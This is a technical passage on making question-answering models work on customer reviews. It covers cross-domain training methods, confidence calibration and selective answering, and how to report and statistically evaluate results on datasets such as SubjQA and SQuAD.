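If training on the selected questions raises exact match, for example from 40 to 42, the update raises the estimates for those questions and lowers them for the rest. If exact match falls, the update does the opposite. The program then resets the question-answering model and repeats the process with a new batch. A difficult question can therefore receive a high estimate if training on it helps.

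They tested the method on NewsQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and report that it substantially outperformed both older filters. Models trained on generated questions plus about 15% of the human-labelled questions in the target domain did about as well as models trained on all the labelled questions.

That saving is less impressive for reviews. Yue and colleagues give 60,000 to 100,000 questions as the typical size of a full training set, so 15% would be 9,000 to 15,000, roughly the size of all of SubjQA. The filter itself needs fewer labels, about 1,000 in their experiments, but that is still nearly as many as SubjQA has for training in a whole domain.

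Their results also assume that someone has already chosen the answers in step 2. They say that selecting them automatically would add more noise. This could be a serious problem on reviews, because a program that looks for names and dates would miss most opinions. An opinion extractor like the one used to build SubjQA could suggest better answers, although it would sometimes make mistakes.

A current large language model could do steps 2 and 3 without further training, and a developer could ask it for the kinds of questions customers ask. This would remove one weakness of the older recipe, where a generator trained on SQuAD tends to write SQuAD-style questions. The developer would still need to filter the results and collect some real customer questions to check whether the training had worked.

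### Training a model to ignore the domain

Adversarial training is meant to make a model's features the same for every kind of text. The reasoning is that if the features don't depend on whether a passage is an encyclopedia article or a review, what the model learns on one should also work on the other.

The method adds a second output layer, a domain classifier, which tries to tell from the features where a passage comes from. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the shared language model, $\phi$ those of the question-answering layer and $\psi$ those of the domain classifier. Training solves

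$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\max_{\psi}\;L_{\text{QA}}(\theta,\phi)-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}(\theta,\psi)$$

The domain classifier learns to reduce its own error, $L_{\text{domain}}$, while the shared model learns to answer questions well and to increase the classifier's error. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the shared model's training gives to increasing that error. A gradient reversal layer implements this by multiplying the classifier's gradient by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the shared model.

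A developer could use this method without labelled reviews. SQuAD would provide the questions for $L_{\text{QA}}$, and the classifier would train on SQuAD passages and reviews, since the source of each text is already known.

In the MRQA competition, a team from 42Maru and Samsung Research trained its model adversarially against a classifier that predicted which dataset each example came from. According to Fisch and colleagues, adversarial training added 1.9 F1 points to BERT-Base on the new datasets but only 0.4 to BERT-Large. It helped on nine of the twelve datasets and hurt on the other three. The smaller gain for the larger model suggests that better pretraining may already provide much of this benefit.

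Muttenthaler tried adversarial training on SubjQA, with a gradient reversal layer and $\lambda=1$. Without any extra task, his DistilBERT scored 76.49 F1.

| Use of the domain classifier | Equal shares | Two-thirds on question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extra task | 76.17 | 76.35 |
| Gradient reversal | 76.17 | 76.35 |
| Simple reversal | 76.48 | 76.49 |

The first two rows are identical, and so are their exact match scores. Two models with opposite training goals would rarely score this closely on 4,075 questions, let alone twice. Perhaps the reversal had no effect in these runs, or the table repeats the same results by mistake. Either way, we can learn little about gradient reversal from these results.

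The simple version reverses the goal for the classifier as well, so the classifier learns to give wrong answers. This is a weaker test of the idea, because the classifier can do that even when the features clearly reveal the domain. The shared model then gets little training signal to change.

These experiments also don't test whether adversarial training helps a model that has no labelled reviews, which is the case that matters most here. Muttenthaler trained the models in the table on labelled questions from all six SubjQA domains, and the classifier had to distinguish between review domains, such as hotels and books, rather than between reviews and Wikipedia. Adversarial training added nothing for these models, which already had plenty of labelled reviews.

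Another reason to expect only modest gains on SubjQA is that adversarial training addresses differences in the passages, but SubjQA also differs from SQuAD in its questions and in the length of its answers. Making the features of a review look like those of a Wikipedia article would not teach the model to select longer answers. It might make this harder to learn later, because the model could no longer use the type of text as a clue to answer length.

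### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed besides SQuAD | Extra work | Results on customer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on review questions | About 1,000 labelled review questions | One short training run | Large gains on SubjQA |
| Predicting subjectivity | Labelled review questions with ratings | A second output layer | Average gain of 2 F1 points in one study, none in another |
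| More question-answering datasets | Existing labelled datasets | A longer training run | One strong model on Amazon reviews, little or no added robustness for many others |
| Further pretraining | Unlabelled reviews | A long training run before SQuAD | Mixed results, but on other kinds of text |
| Generated questions | Unlabelled reviews, plus about 1,000 labelled questions for the learned filter | A generator, a filter and repeated training runs | Good results, but on other kinds of text |
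| Adversarial training | Passages from each domain | A domain classifier | No clear gain on SubjQA |

Labels are fairly cheap. At the 5 cents per annotation that Bjerva and colleagues paid, marking answers for 1,300 question-review pairs would cost $65, plus the cost of writing the questions. Some of SubjQA's labels are faulty, so it would be sensible to pay more for careful work or have several people label each question. Even at ten times the price, the labels would probably cost less than paying an engineer to build and tune a question generator with a learned filter.

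For most developers, the best plan is to take the strongest pretrained model they can run and fine-tune it first on SQuAD 2.0, then on about a thousand labelled questions about their own reviews. They need some labelled questions anyway to measure whether any method works. Further pretraining and generated questions make more sense for developers who have many product categories and can't label a thousand questions for each.

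Better training also can't help if the system gives the model the wrong review. The O'Reilly chapter describes a system that searches a product's reviews and then looks for an answer in the ones it finds. A keyword search put a relevant review among its top three results for 95% of the test questions, and a neural search did no better. The fine-tuned model still scored lower when it had to choose an answer from ten retrieved reviews than when it received the right one.

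## Can a model tell when it should not answer?

A system that answers questions about reviews does less harm if it withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. In selective answering, the system shows an answer only when its confidence, an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, reaches a threshold. Kamath, Jia and Liang found in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) that a SQuAD-trained model's own probabilities are a poor guide to whether its answers are right when some questions come from unfamiliar text.

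### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For $N$ questions, let $c_i$ be the confidence on question $i$, $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $\gamma$ be the threshold. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[c_i\ge\gamma],\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i\ge\gamma]}$$

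Suppose a model has these (invented) confidences on ten questions.

| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too, though not at every step.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
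|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

A shop that wants at least 80% of its answers to be right can answer six of these questions. It could answer seven if the four wrong answers had the four lowest confidences.

Only the order of the confidences matters here, so halving all of them, along with the threshold, would not change which questions the model answers. A model can therefore still be useful if it is overconfident on every question, but if it is overconfident on only some, those questions rank too high.

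### Why raw probabilities fail on mixed questions

Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions. Every question had an answer, and none of the passages were customer reviews. The model's exact match score was 81 on SQuAD, between 40 and 48 on four of the other datasets, and 18 on SearchQA.

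The simplest measure of confidence was the probability that the model gave its chosen span. This probability was lower on unfamiliar data, but not low enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. When it was about 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A single threshold would accept or reject both groups of answers together, although those on unfamiliar data are almost three times as likely to be wrong.

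One likely reason is that BERT's probabilities only compare spans within one passage, so a poor span can get a high probability if the others score even lower. Fine-tuning on SQuAD trains the model to give right answers high probabilities on SQuAD, but gives it no examples of its mistakes on other text.

Refusing every unfamiliar question also works poorly, because the model gets many of them right. When Kamath and colleagues used a detector of unfamiliar data to decide which questions to answer, the model could answer only 38% of them at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when they used its raw probabilities.

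### Training a calibrator

A better method is to train a second program, called a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer is right. Kamath and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the passage length, the length of the predicted answer, and the model's five highest span probabilities.

The calibrator learned from 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model hadn't trained on and 1,600 questions from one other dataset, each with the model's answer marked right or wrong. It was then tested on a mixture of SQuAD and a different unfamiliar dataset. For example, a calibrator trained on SQuAD and NewsQA might be tested on SQuAD and TriviaQA. The table gives average coverage over all 20 pairings of training and test datasets.

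| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Model's own probability, with 2,000 questions from the other dataset added to its training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Original model's answers in perfect order | 74.9% | 66.6% |

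Data from another domain can help because it includes wrong answers to which the model gave a high probability. The calibrator can learn what these cases have in common, and some of what it learns applies to a third domain. This transfer worked best between similar datasets, such as TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use text from web searches. But the extra domain added only 2.4 points of coverage at 80% accuracy. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone already achieved about 70% of the gain over raw probabilities.

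Passage length was an important feature. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing answer length lowered it by only 0.4 points. Long passages contain more possible answers, but passage length also helps identify which dataset a question came from. It would be little help in identifying the Amazon reviews in SQuADShifts, which are the same length as SQuAD's paragraphs.

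Accuracy also differed between the two halves of the test. With the calibrator, the model was right on 89% of the SQuAD questions it answered but only 60% of the unfamiliar ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%.

Judging from the published averages, the model answered about 76% of the SQuAD questions and 36% of the unfamiliar ones with the calibrator, compared with about 59% and 37% with raw probabilities. Nearly all the extra coverage was therefore on SQuAD questions. The calibrator ranked unfamiliar questions lower, which made it safe to answer more SQuAD questions, but people asking unfamiliar questions gained very little.

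When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over raw probabilities. A shop that answers questions only from its reviews may therefore need only a probability threshold chosen on review questions. It can also train the model itself on any labelled review questions it has. In the experiments, training on extra questions worked better than a calibrator when those questions came from the same dataset as the unfamiliar test questions.

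These figures are based on exact match. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62% were valid alternatives or slightly different spans. SubjQA's long reference answers would probably produce more of these false errors.

### Doubt and unanswerable questions

A model may need to decline to answer because it is likely to be wrong or because the passage contains no answer. Suppose a customer asks whether a restaurant has a romantic vibe. If the review discusses only parking, the system should say that the review doesn't mention this. If the review says "perfect for a date night" but the model has low confidence in that span, the system could show the customer the review or try a stronger model, since the review does contain an answer.

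BERT's no-answer score and a confidence threshold can both result in no answer, so they are easy to confuse. Kamath and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. With the best threshold, the calibrator reached an exact match of 54.0 and raw probabilities reached 53.1. Always giving the more common response would have scored 48.9.

Training on unanswerable questions didn't help a model judge which of its answers were likely to be wrong. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions, was about as good at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones as a model trained on SQuAD 1.1, which doesn't. This makes sense because SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble its answerable ones, whereas the questions in the mixed test were unfamiliar but had answers.

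The calibrator had seen only answerable questions. One trained on unanswerable questions as well might learn to recognise both kinds, which a system for reviews needs to handle.

### Signs of a right answer inside the model

Confidence can also come from the vectors that a model computes for each token. Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, found that the vectors of an answer's tokens tend to be more alike when the model answers correctly. For an answer with $n$ tokens and vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, they measured the average similarity of all pairs:

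$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\cos(h_j,h_k)$$

They calculated the similarity at each of DistilBERT's six layers, after removing minor variation from the vectors. For the correct hotel answer "great bathroom", it rose from 0.29 at the third layer to 0.62 at the fourth. On SubjQA, the average similarity in the last three layers was 0.11 to 0.13 higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

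A small neural network then used the similarities to predict whether each answer was right. Its reported accuracy was 91.4% on SQuAD and 80.7% on SubjQA. Judging by the published baseline scores, always predicting the more common outcome would be about 84% accurate on SQuAD and 73% on SubjQA, so the network improved on that by 7 or 8 points.

The next table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting right and wrong answers. The simple clues include the answer's length and its word overlap with the question.

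| Information used | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common outcome) | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Simple clues | 87.2 | 61.9 |
| Similarity alone | 49.2 | 69.4 |
| Best combination of the two | 88.4 | 76.4 |

Similarity added little on SQuAD but a good deal on SubjQA.

Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the predictor on 700 SQuAD examples and 475 SubjQA examples marked right or wrong, and marking them requires reference answers. They write that the method needs no labelled data, but this is true only for new questions after training. They also trained and tested within each dataset, so the results don't show whether a predictor trained on Wikipedia would work on a shop's reviews.

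A more serious problem may be that the similarity seems to have been computed over the reference answer instead of the predicted one. In the SQuAD example, the model's prediction is wrong, but the similarities are listed for "atheistic", the correct answer. A system in use would have only the prediction, so its accuracy could be lower.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) later tested whether such signals carry over to new tasks. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise right answers from a language model's internal vectors, using seven datasets that included SQuAD. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed elsewhere, and training on six datasets didn't solve the problem for the seventh.

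*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, using the model's state after the question but before it starts to answer. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted correctness on other knowledge datasets. The two findings are compatible, since both show transfer between general-knowledge questions. Neither study tested finding an opinion in a supplied review, which is a rather different task.

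### Guarantees on the error rate

Even a good confidence measure needs a threshold for deciding when to answer. A developer can choose one using a calibration set, a group of labelled questions kept out of training. The loosest threshold that meets the target on that set tends to do so partly by luck.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, allow for luck by calculating how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If a threshold accepts $m$ calibration answers and $w$ are wrong, the upper limit is

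$$R_{\text{upper}}=\max\{R:\Pr(\text{Binomial}(m,R)\le w)\ge\delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, such as 5%. For example, 10 errors in 100 answers give an upper limit of about 16%, so the threshold fails a 15% target. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers the limit is about 12%, and the threshold passes.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, use a looser rule. For a target error rate $\alpha$, a threshold passes if

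$$w\le\alpha m-1$$

With a 15% target and 100 accepted answers, this allows 14 errors. The guarantee is also weaker, because it applies to the average over possible calibration sets, whereas COIN's is meant to hold for 95% of them. In return, the system can keep more correct answers. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters kept 72% of its correct answers under LEC and 62% under a rule like COIN's.

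Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, compared these rules at a target of 15%, using 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, a dataset of conversations about passages.

| Rule for the threshold | Average risk | Coverage | Splits with risk above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest that met the target on the calibration set | 16.6% | 55.8% | 67% |
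| LEC | 14.8% | 45.8% | 27% |
| Lin and Dong's rule | 14.5% | 42.6% | 14% |
| Upper limit, as in COIN | 12.6% | 35.4% | 3% |

The obvious rule missed its target in two-thirds of the splits, even though the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset. Lin and Dong add a safety margin and also require stricter thresholds to pass. They promise control of the average risk only as the calibration set becomes very large.

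### When the domain changes

All three guarantees assume that the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. LEC needs only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the calibration and test examples is equally likely. Calibrating on Wikipedia and then answering questions about reviews breaks both assumptions. The calculation still produces a threshold, but that threshold no longer guarantees the error rate.

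Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had a risk of about 40% on the unfamiliar half of the mixed test at the threshold that gave 20% risk overall. If users stopped asking Wikipedia questions, the system's error rate would double, even with the same model and threshold.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a related guarantee on multiple-choice questions. Each model returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Each of the 16 models fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half.

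As a remedy, they give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. A classifier estimates the probability $p(z)$ that a question with sentence vector $z$ comes from the new domain. With $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ questions from the two domains, the weight is

$$r(z)=\frac{p(z)}{1-p(z)}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

This method needs questions from the new domain but not their answers. It brought the success rate closer to 90% but made the sets larger. A selective system would probably have to answer fewer questions instead.

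Weighting can correct for a different mix of questions, but not for a change in what counts as the right answer to the same question. SubjQA's annotators mark longer spans than SQuAD's, so weighted Wikipedia questions would still give a misleading error rate on SubjQA. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far their method can fall short, but that limit depends on differences in the scores that a developer can't measure without labels.

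Stricter limits on wrong answers can also make a system reject so many right answers that it is of little use. Azizian and colleagues tried to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a task that their probes hadn't seen. A standard method accepted 25% on average, but 47% or more on the worst fifth of tasks. A stricter method accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also only 24% of the right ones.

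A risk guarantee can fail even if only the order of the questions changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical and mathematical test questions, for instance from easy to hard. On one ordering of the maths questions, a standard method with a 5% risk target had a risk of 14.6% and missed that target in all ten runs. The paper's own method met its target in every run. A shop could face a similar change if a new product led customers to ask many difficult questions.

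For reviews, the safest approach is to calibrate on labelled review questions that the model hasn't trained on, and to recalibrate when the products or questions change. With more labels, the system can answer more questions. On CoQA, Lin and Dong's rule gave 31% coverage with 100 calibration questions and missed its 15% target in 26% of splits. With 1,000 questions, coverage rose to 46% and the rule missed its target in 13% of splits.

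## How should cross-domain results be reported?

The same score on reviews can look like a large loss or no loss, depending on what it is compared with. For example, deepset, a software company, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on SQuAD 2.0 and released the model with these scores.

| Test set | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| SQuADShifts, new Wikipedia | 81.2 | 90.6 |
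| SQuADShifts, New York Times | 82.9 | 90.8 |
| SQuADShifts, Reddit | 71.6 | 82.9 |
| SQuADShifts, Amazon | 69.9 | 83.3 |

The model's F1 score is 7.3 points lower on Amazon reviews than on the new Wikipedia set, which is the fairest baseline, and 8.6 points lower than on SQuAD 1.1. Its score on Amazon reviews is slightly higher than its SQuAD 2.0 score, but SQuAD 2.0 is a poor baseline because it includes unanswerable questions and the Amazon set doesn't.

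Changing the version of SQuAD can also cause a large drop in F1, even when the text stays the same. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results on the squad_v2 config and validation split of squad_v2*, a proposed edit to the model card of a DistilBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1, lists an F1 of 87.0 on SQuAD 1.1 and 43.6 on SQuAD 2.0. If the model never abstains, its F1 on the 49.9% of SQuAD 2.0 questions that have an answer is $43.6/0.499$, or about 87, which matches its SQuAD 1.1 score.

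### A reporting checklist

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Every dataset the model trained on, in order, with the version of SQuAD | Blaming review text when the model never learned to abstain |
| The test files, with the number of questions and how many have answers | Comparing scores from different copies of SubjQA |
| Exact match and F1 for each domain, the average and the worst domain | Overlooking a domain where the model fails |
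| Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions | Mistaking frequent abstention for good answers |
| The scores of trivial programs, such as one that always abstains | Treating 50 F1 as partial success when doing nothing scores 49 |
| A human score on the same questions | Blaming the model for unclear questions or faulty references |
| How the developer chose the checkpoint, threshold and any prompt | Calling a result transfer when labelled reviews helped produce it |
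| Confidence intervals and the number of training runs | Mistaking chance for improvement |

A report should also specify whether the model was allowed to abstain. deepset's model scored 91.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but 84.0 on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, which come from SQuAD 1.1. Most likely, the model had to answer every question in the SQuAD 1.1 test but wrongly declined some on SQuAD 2.0. If it also had to answer every question in the Amazon test, it would probably score lower in a shop's system that lets it abstain.

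Reports should also state how they average scores across domains. Muttenthaler's SQuAD 2.0 model averages 58.4 exact match on SubjQA when domains are weighted equally, but 54.8 when questions are, because its weakest domain, hotels, has the most questions in his test set. Weighting domains equally is usually better for judging transfer, since the number of questions per domain is an arbitrary result of how the dataset was split.

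An average across domains can hide a failure in one of them. Hupkes and colleagues describe a similar problem with groups of people, where a model's score on its worst group can show a weakness that the average hides. But chance tends to make the lowest of several scores too low. If a model's true exact match were 75 in all six SubjQA domains, the lowest measured score would average about 72.

The human score matters most when two datasets have different questions and annotators. Miller and colleagues note that human F1 is 10 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD 1.1, so a model's F1 could drop by the same amount without the model doing any worse relative to people.

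### Why tuning on reviews changes the test

Developers usually save several checkpoints, or copies of the model at different stages of training, and keep the one with the best development score. If they choose it using restaurant questions, the restaurant test no longer measures how well a model developed with Wikipedia questions alone can do, even if the restaurant questions never changed the model's weights.

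Tuning the abstention threshold is an extreme example. Suppose a SQuAD-trained model never finds the right span in a restaurant review and, with a threshold chosen on SQuAD, rarely abstains. Its F1 would be close to zero. A developer who tuned the threshold on SubjQA's 267 restaurant development questions would find that always abstaining works best. The model would then score 48.9 on the test set without having learned anything about reviews, and the gain would come entirely from the restaurant labels.

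Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test questions is worse, because chance also inflates the chosen checkpoint's score. With 266 questions, the top scorer among ten equally good checkpoints would appear about 4 points better than it is if their errors were unrelated. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

Prompts raise the same issue. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between giving a language model worked examples from the original dataset and giving it examples from the new one. The paper's question-answering prompt also instructs the model to answer with the shortest possible phrase. That suits SQuAD but would lower scores on SubjQA, where the reference answers are long. A researcher who rewrote the prompt after looking at those answers would be tuning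 on the target domain.

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish domain generalisation, which tests a model on a new domain, from domain adaptation, which adjusts the model to that domain. A shop with labelled reviews should adapt its model, but it shouldn't report the adapted model's accuracy as that of a model trained only on Wikipedia.

### Leaving one review domain out

Leave-one-domain-out testing measures how well a model handles a kind of review that was missing from its training. For SubjQA, the protocol is:

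1. Choose a domain, such as restaurants, and set aside all of its questions, including the training and development ones.
2. Train the model on the training questions from the other five domains.
3. Choose the checkpoint, training settings and threshold using only those five domains' development questions.
4. Test the finished model once on the restaurant test questions.
5. Repeat the process for each of the other domains, starting from the original pretrained model each time.
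6. Report all six scores and their average.

| Domain left out | Training questions | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 6,502 | 1,257 | 512 |
| Restaurants | 6,267 | 1,220 | 266 |
| Movies | 6,298 | 1,226 | 291 |
| Books | 6,353 | 1,231 | 345 |
| Electronics | 6,372 | 1,232 | 358 |
| Groceries | 6,543 | 1,269 | 591 |

Training a model on five review domains and testing it on another measures something different from training it on Wikipedia and testing it on reviews. The model has already seen opinion questions, long answers and SubjQA's kind of unanswerable question, and has learned where SubjQA's annotators tend to begin and end an answer. The main change at test time is the subject of the reviews. The result is useful to a shop that has labels for some products and wants to add a new category, but not to a company that has no labelled reviews and wants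 to estimate how well a model will perform.

Running all three kinds of model on the same test questions shows where the gains come from. Let $F_{\text{wiki}}$ be the F1 of a Wikipedia-only model on one domain, $F_{\text{five}}$ the F1 after training on the other five domains, and $F_{\text{six}}$ the F1 after training on all six. Then

$$F_{\text{six}}-F_{\text{wiki}}=\underbrace{(F_{\text{five}}-F_{\text{wiki}})}_{\text{gain from other reviews}}+\underbrace{(F_{\text{six}}-F_{\text{five}})}_{\text{gain from the domain's own labels}}$$

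With invented scores of 58, 70 and 74, other kinds of review would account for 12 of the 16 points gained.

Four of the six domains use Amazon reviews, so leaving out electronics still leaves three Amazon domains in the training data. A stricter test would train on hotels and restaurants and test on the four Amazon domains.

Questions may also repeat across domains. Bjerva and colleagues kept topics separate between the training and test sets within each domain, but hotel guests and diners both comment on service, so the same question could be in the hotel training set and the restaurant test set. Researchers should check for repeated questions and report the score without them.

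Differences in the amount of training data also complicate the comparison. A model trained only on restaurants has 1,400 questions, while one trained on the other five domains has over 6,000. A researcher could compare the kinds of data fairly by taking 280 questions from each of the other five domains, for the same total of 1,400.

### How precise is a score?

A test set is a sample, so a different set of questions would give a somewhat different score. For exact match, if a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions right, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

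$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. The table gives the margins for an exact match of 75%.

| Test questions | $n$ | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, answerable only | 136 | ±7.3 |
| Restaurants | 266 | ±5.2 |
| Groceries | 591 | ±3.5 |
| All six domains | 2,363 | ±1.7 |

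A restaurant score of 75% is therefore compatible with a true score from about 70% to 80%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For F1, the standard deviation of the individual questions' scores replaces $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Apart from a tiny sampling correction, this standard deviation can't be larger than that expression for the same average score, so the table's margins are also upper limits for an F1 of 75.

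Small samples can mislead, even in a dataset's own documentation. Bjerva and colleagues inspected 50 random question-review pairs and found about 48% unanswerable because the opinions behind them were unrelated. With a margin of error of about 14 points, that figure is just compatible with the 35% of questions they report as unanswerable in the whole dataset.

These intervals describe only the six domains in SubjQA, so a claim about reviews in general needs a wider interval. The model from Bjerva and colleagues that also predicts subjectivity gained 2.05 F1 points on average, but the changes ranged from −1.57 to +5.71 across the domains. If we treat the six domains as a sample of all review domains, the 95% interval for the average gain is about −0.8 to +4.9, so the average gain in a new set of domains could well be zero.

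### Comparing models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals. Suppose model A gets 200 of the 266 restaurant questions right and model B gets 186, a difference of 5.3 points. If they had answered different sets of questions, the margin of error on that difference would be 7.6 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

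Here are the same invented results, question by question.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 176 | 24 |
| A wrong | 10 | 56 |

The two models differ on only 34 questions. Let $b$ be the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. The difference and its margin are

$$\bar d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n-\bar d^{\,2}}{n}}$$

With $b=24$ and $c=10$, the margin falls to 4.2 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 9.5 points in A's favour. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 34 questions would happen about 2.4% of the time.

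For F1, the same method uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. This requires each model's individual answers, so researchers should publish them along with the average scores. Pairing can also help show whether model A's drop from Wikipedia to reviews is smaller than model B's, since both models answer the same questions within each domain. It can't help measure a single model's drop, because the two domains have different questions.

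### Why 266 questions may count as fewer

The calculations so far assume that each question is independent evidence, which is not true of SubjQA. A model that misinterprets one review may get every question about it wrong, and one that fails on a question about portion sizes will probably fail on similar questions.

If questions come in groups of average size $m$, and the correlation between scores in the same group is $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of roughly

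$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Bjerva and colleagues count 238 aspects in the restaurant data and 163 in the grocery data, and put a tenth of the topics in each test set. If aspects correspond roughly to topics, the restaurant test set has about 24 topics with 11 questions each, and the grocery test set has about 16 with 37 each. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the margin grows from 5.2 to 7.4 points for restaurants and from 3.5 to 7.5 for groceries. The grocery test set would then be no more precise than the restaurant one, even though it has more than twice as many questions.

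Even a very weak correlation between questions from the same article can matter when each article has many questions. Miller and colleagues' new Wikipedia set has 7,938 questions from only 48 articles, or about 165 per article. If they calculated their margin of ±0.6 F1 as though the questions were independent, a correlation of 0.01 would widen it to about ±1.

Resampling whole topics gives a better interval. A program draws topics at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the test set. It includes all the questions for each topic drawn and recalculates the score or the difference between two models. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Hugging Face's copy of SubjQA makes this possible because each row records the product or business, the review, and the opinion behind the question. With only two dozen topics, the interval will still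 be rough.

### Model cards, GenBench and BOSS

In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues wrote that language researchers had no common best practices for testing robustness. Several standards cover parts of the problem.

A model card is a short document released with a model that records its intended uses, training data and test results. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. deepset's card covers much of the checklist. Its performance section gives separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, but only for SQuAD 2.0. The SQuADShifts scores are in the card's metadata, machine-readable text that many users will never open. The card has no human score, confidence interval or explanation of how deepset chose the abstention threshold.

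Another copy of the card, deepset's *roberta-base for QA*, lists an Amazon F1 of 83.34 instead of 83.28. The difference is trivial but probably comes from the evaluation software, which is a good reason to name the scoring program.

Microsoft's catalogue page for the DistilBERT model, *distilbert-base-cased-distilled-squad*, lists an F1 of 87.1 on SQuAD 1.1 and no score on any other kind of text. It links to sample evaluation code that uses SQuAD 2.0 instead. A user who ran that code would probably get a score near 43.6 and might not know why it was so much lower.

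GenBench, the project behind Hupkes and colleagues' survey, provides an evaluation card for describing tests of generalisation. The card records the purpose of the test, the type of generalisation, the type of shift, where the shifted data came from, and which stages of training and testing the shift occurs between. The table shows one reasonable way to fill in the card for three tests on reviews.

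| | SQuAD model on SQuADShifts Amazon | SQuAD model on SubjQA | Prompted chatbot on SubjQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Practical | Practical | Practical |
| Generalisation | Across domains | Across domains | Across domains |
| Type of shift | Input only | Input and answer conventions | Assumed |
| Source of shift | Naturally different texts | Naturally different texts | Naturally different texts |
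| Where it occurs | Fine-tuning to test | Fine-tuning to test | Pretraining to test |

A shift is "assumed" when researchers haven't checked how the test data differ from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments in 449 papers and found that the share with assumed shifts had grown. They think the likely cause is huge training datasets that outsiders often can't inspect. The evaluation card shows when a shift is assumed, but it has no place for scores, thresholds or baselines, so it can't replace a results table.

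Yuan and colleagues' BOSS benchmark sets standards for choosing the datasets. The training set should be large and varied. The test sets should come from different sources and have little similarity in meaning to the training set. Researchers should prefer candidate test sets that cause the largest drop in performance. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still lists BOSS among the benchmarks for unfamiliar data.

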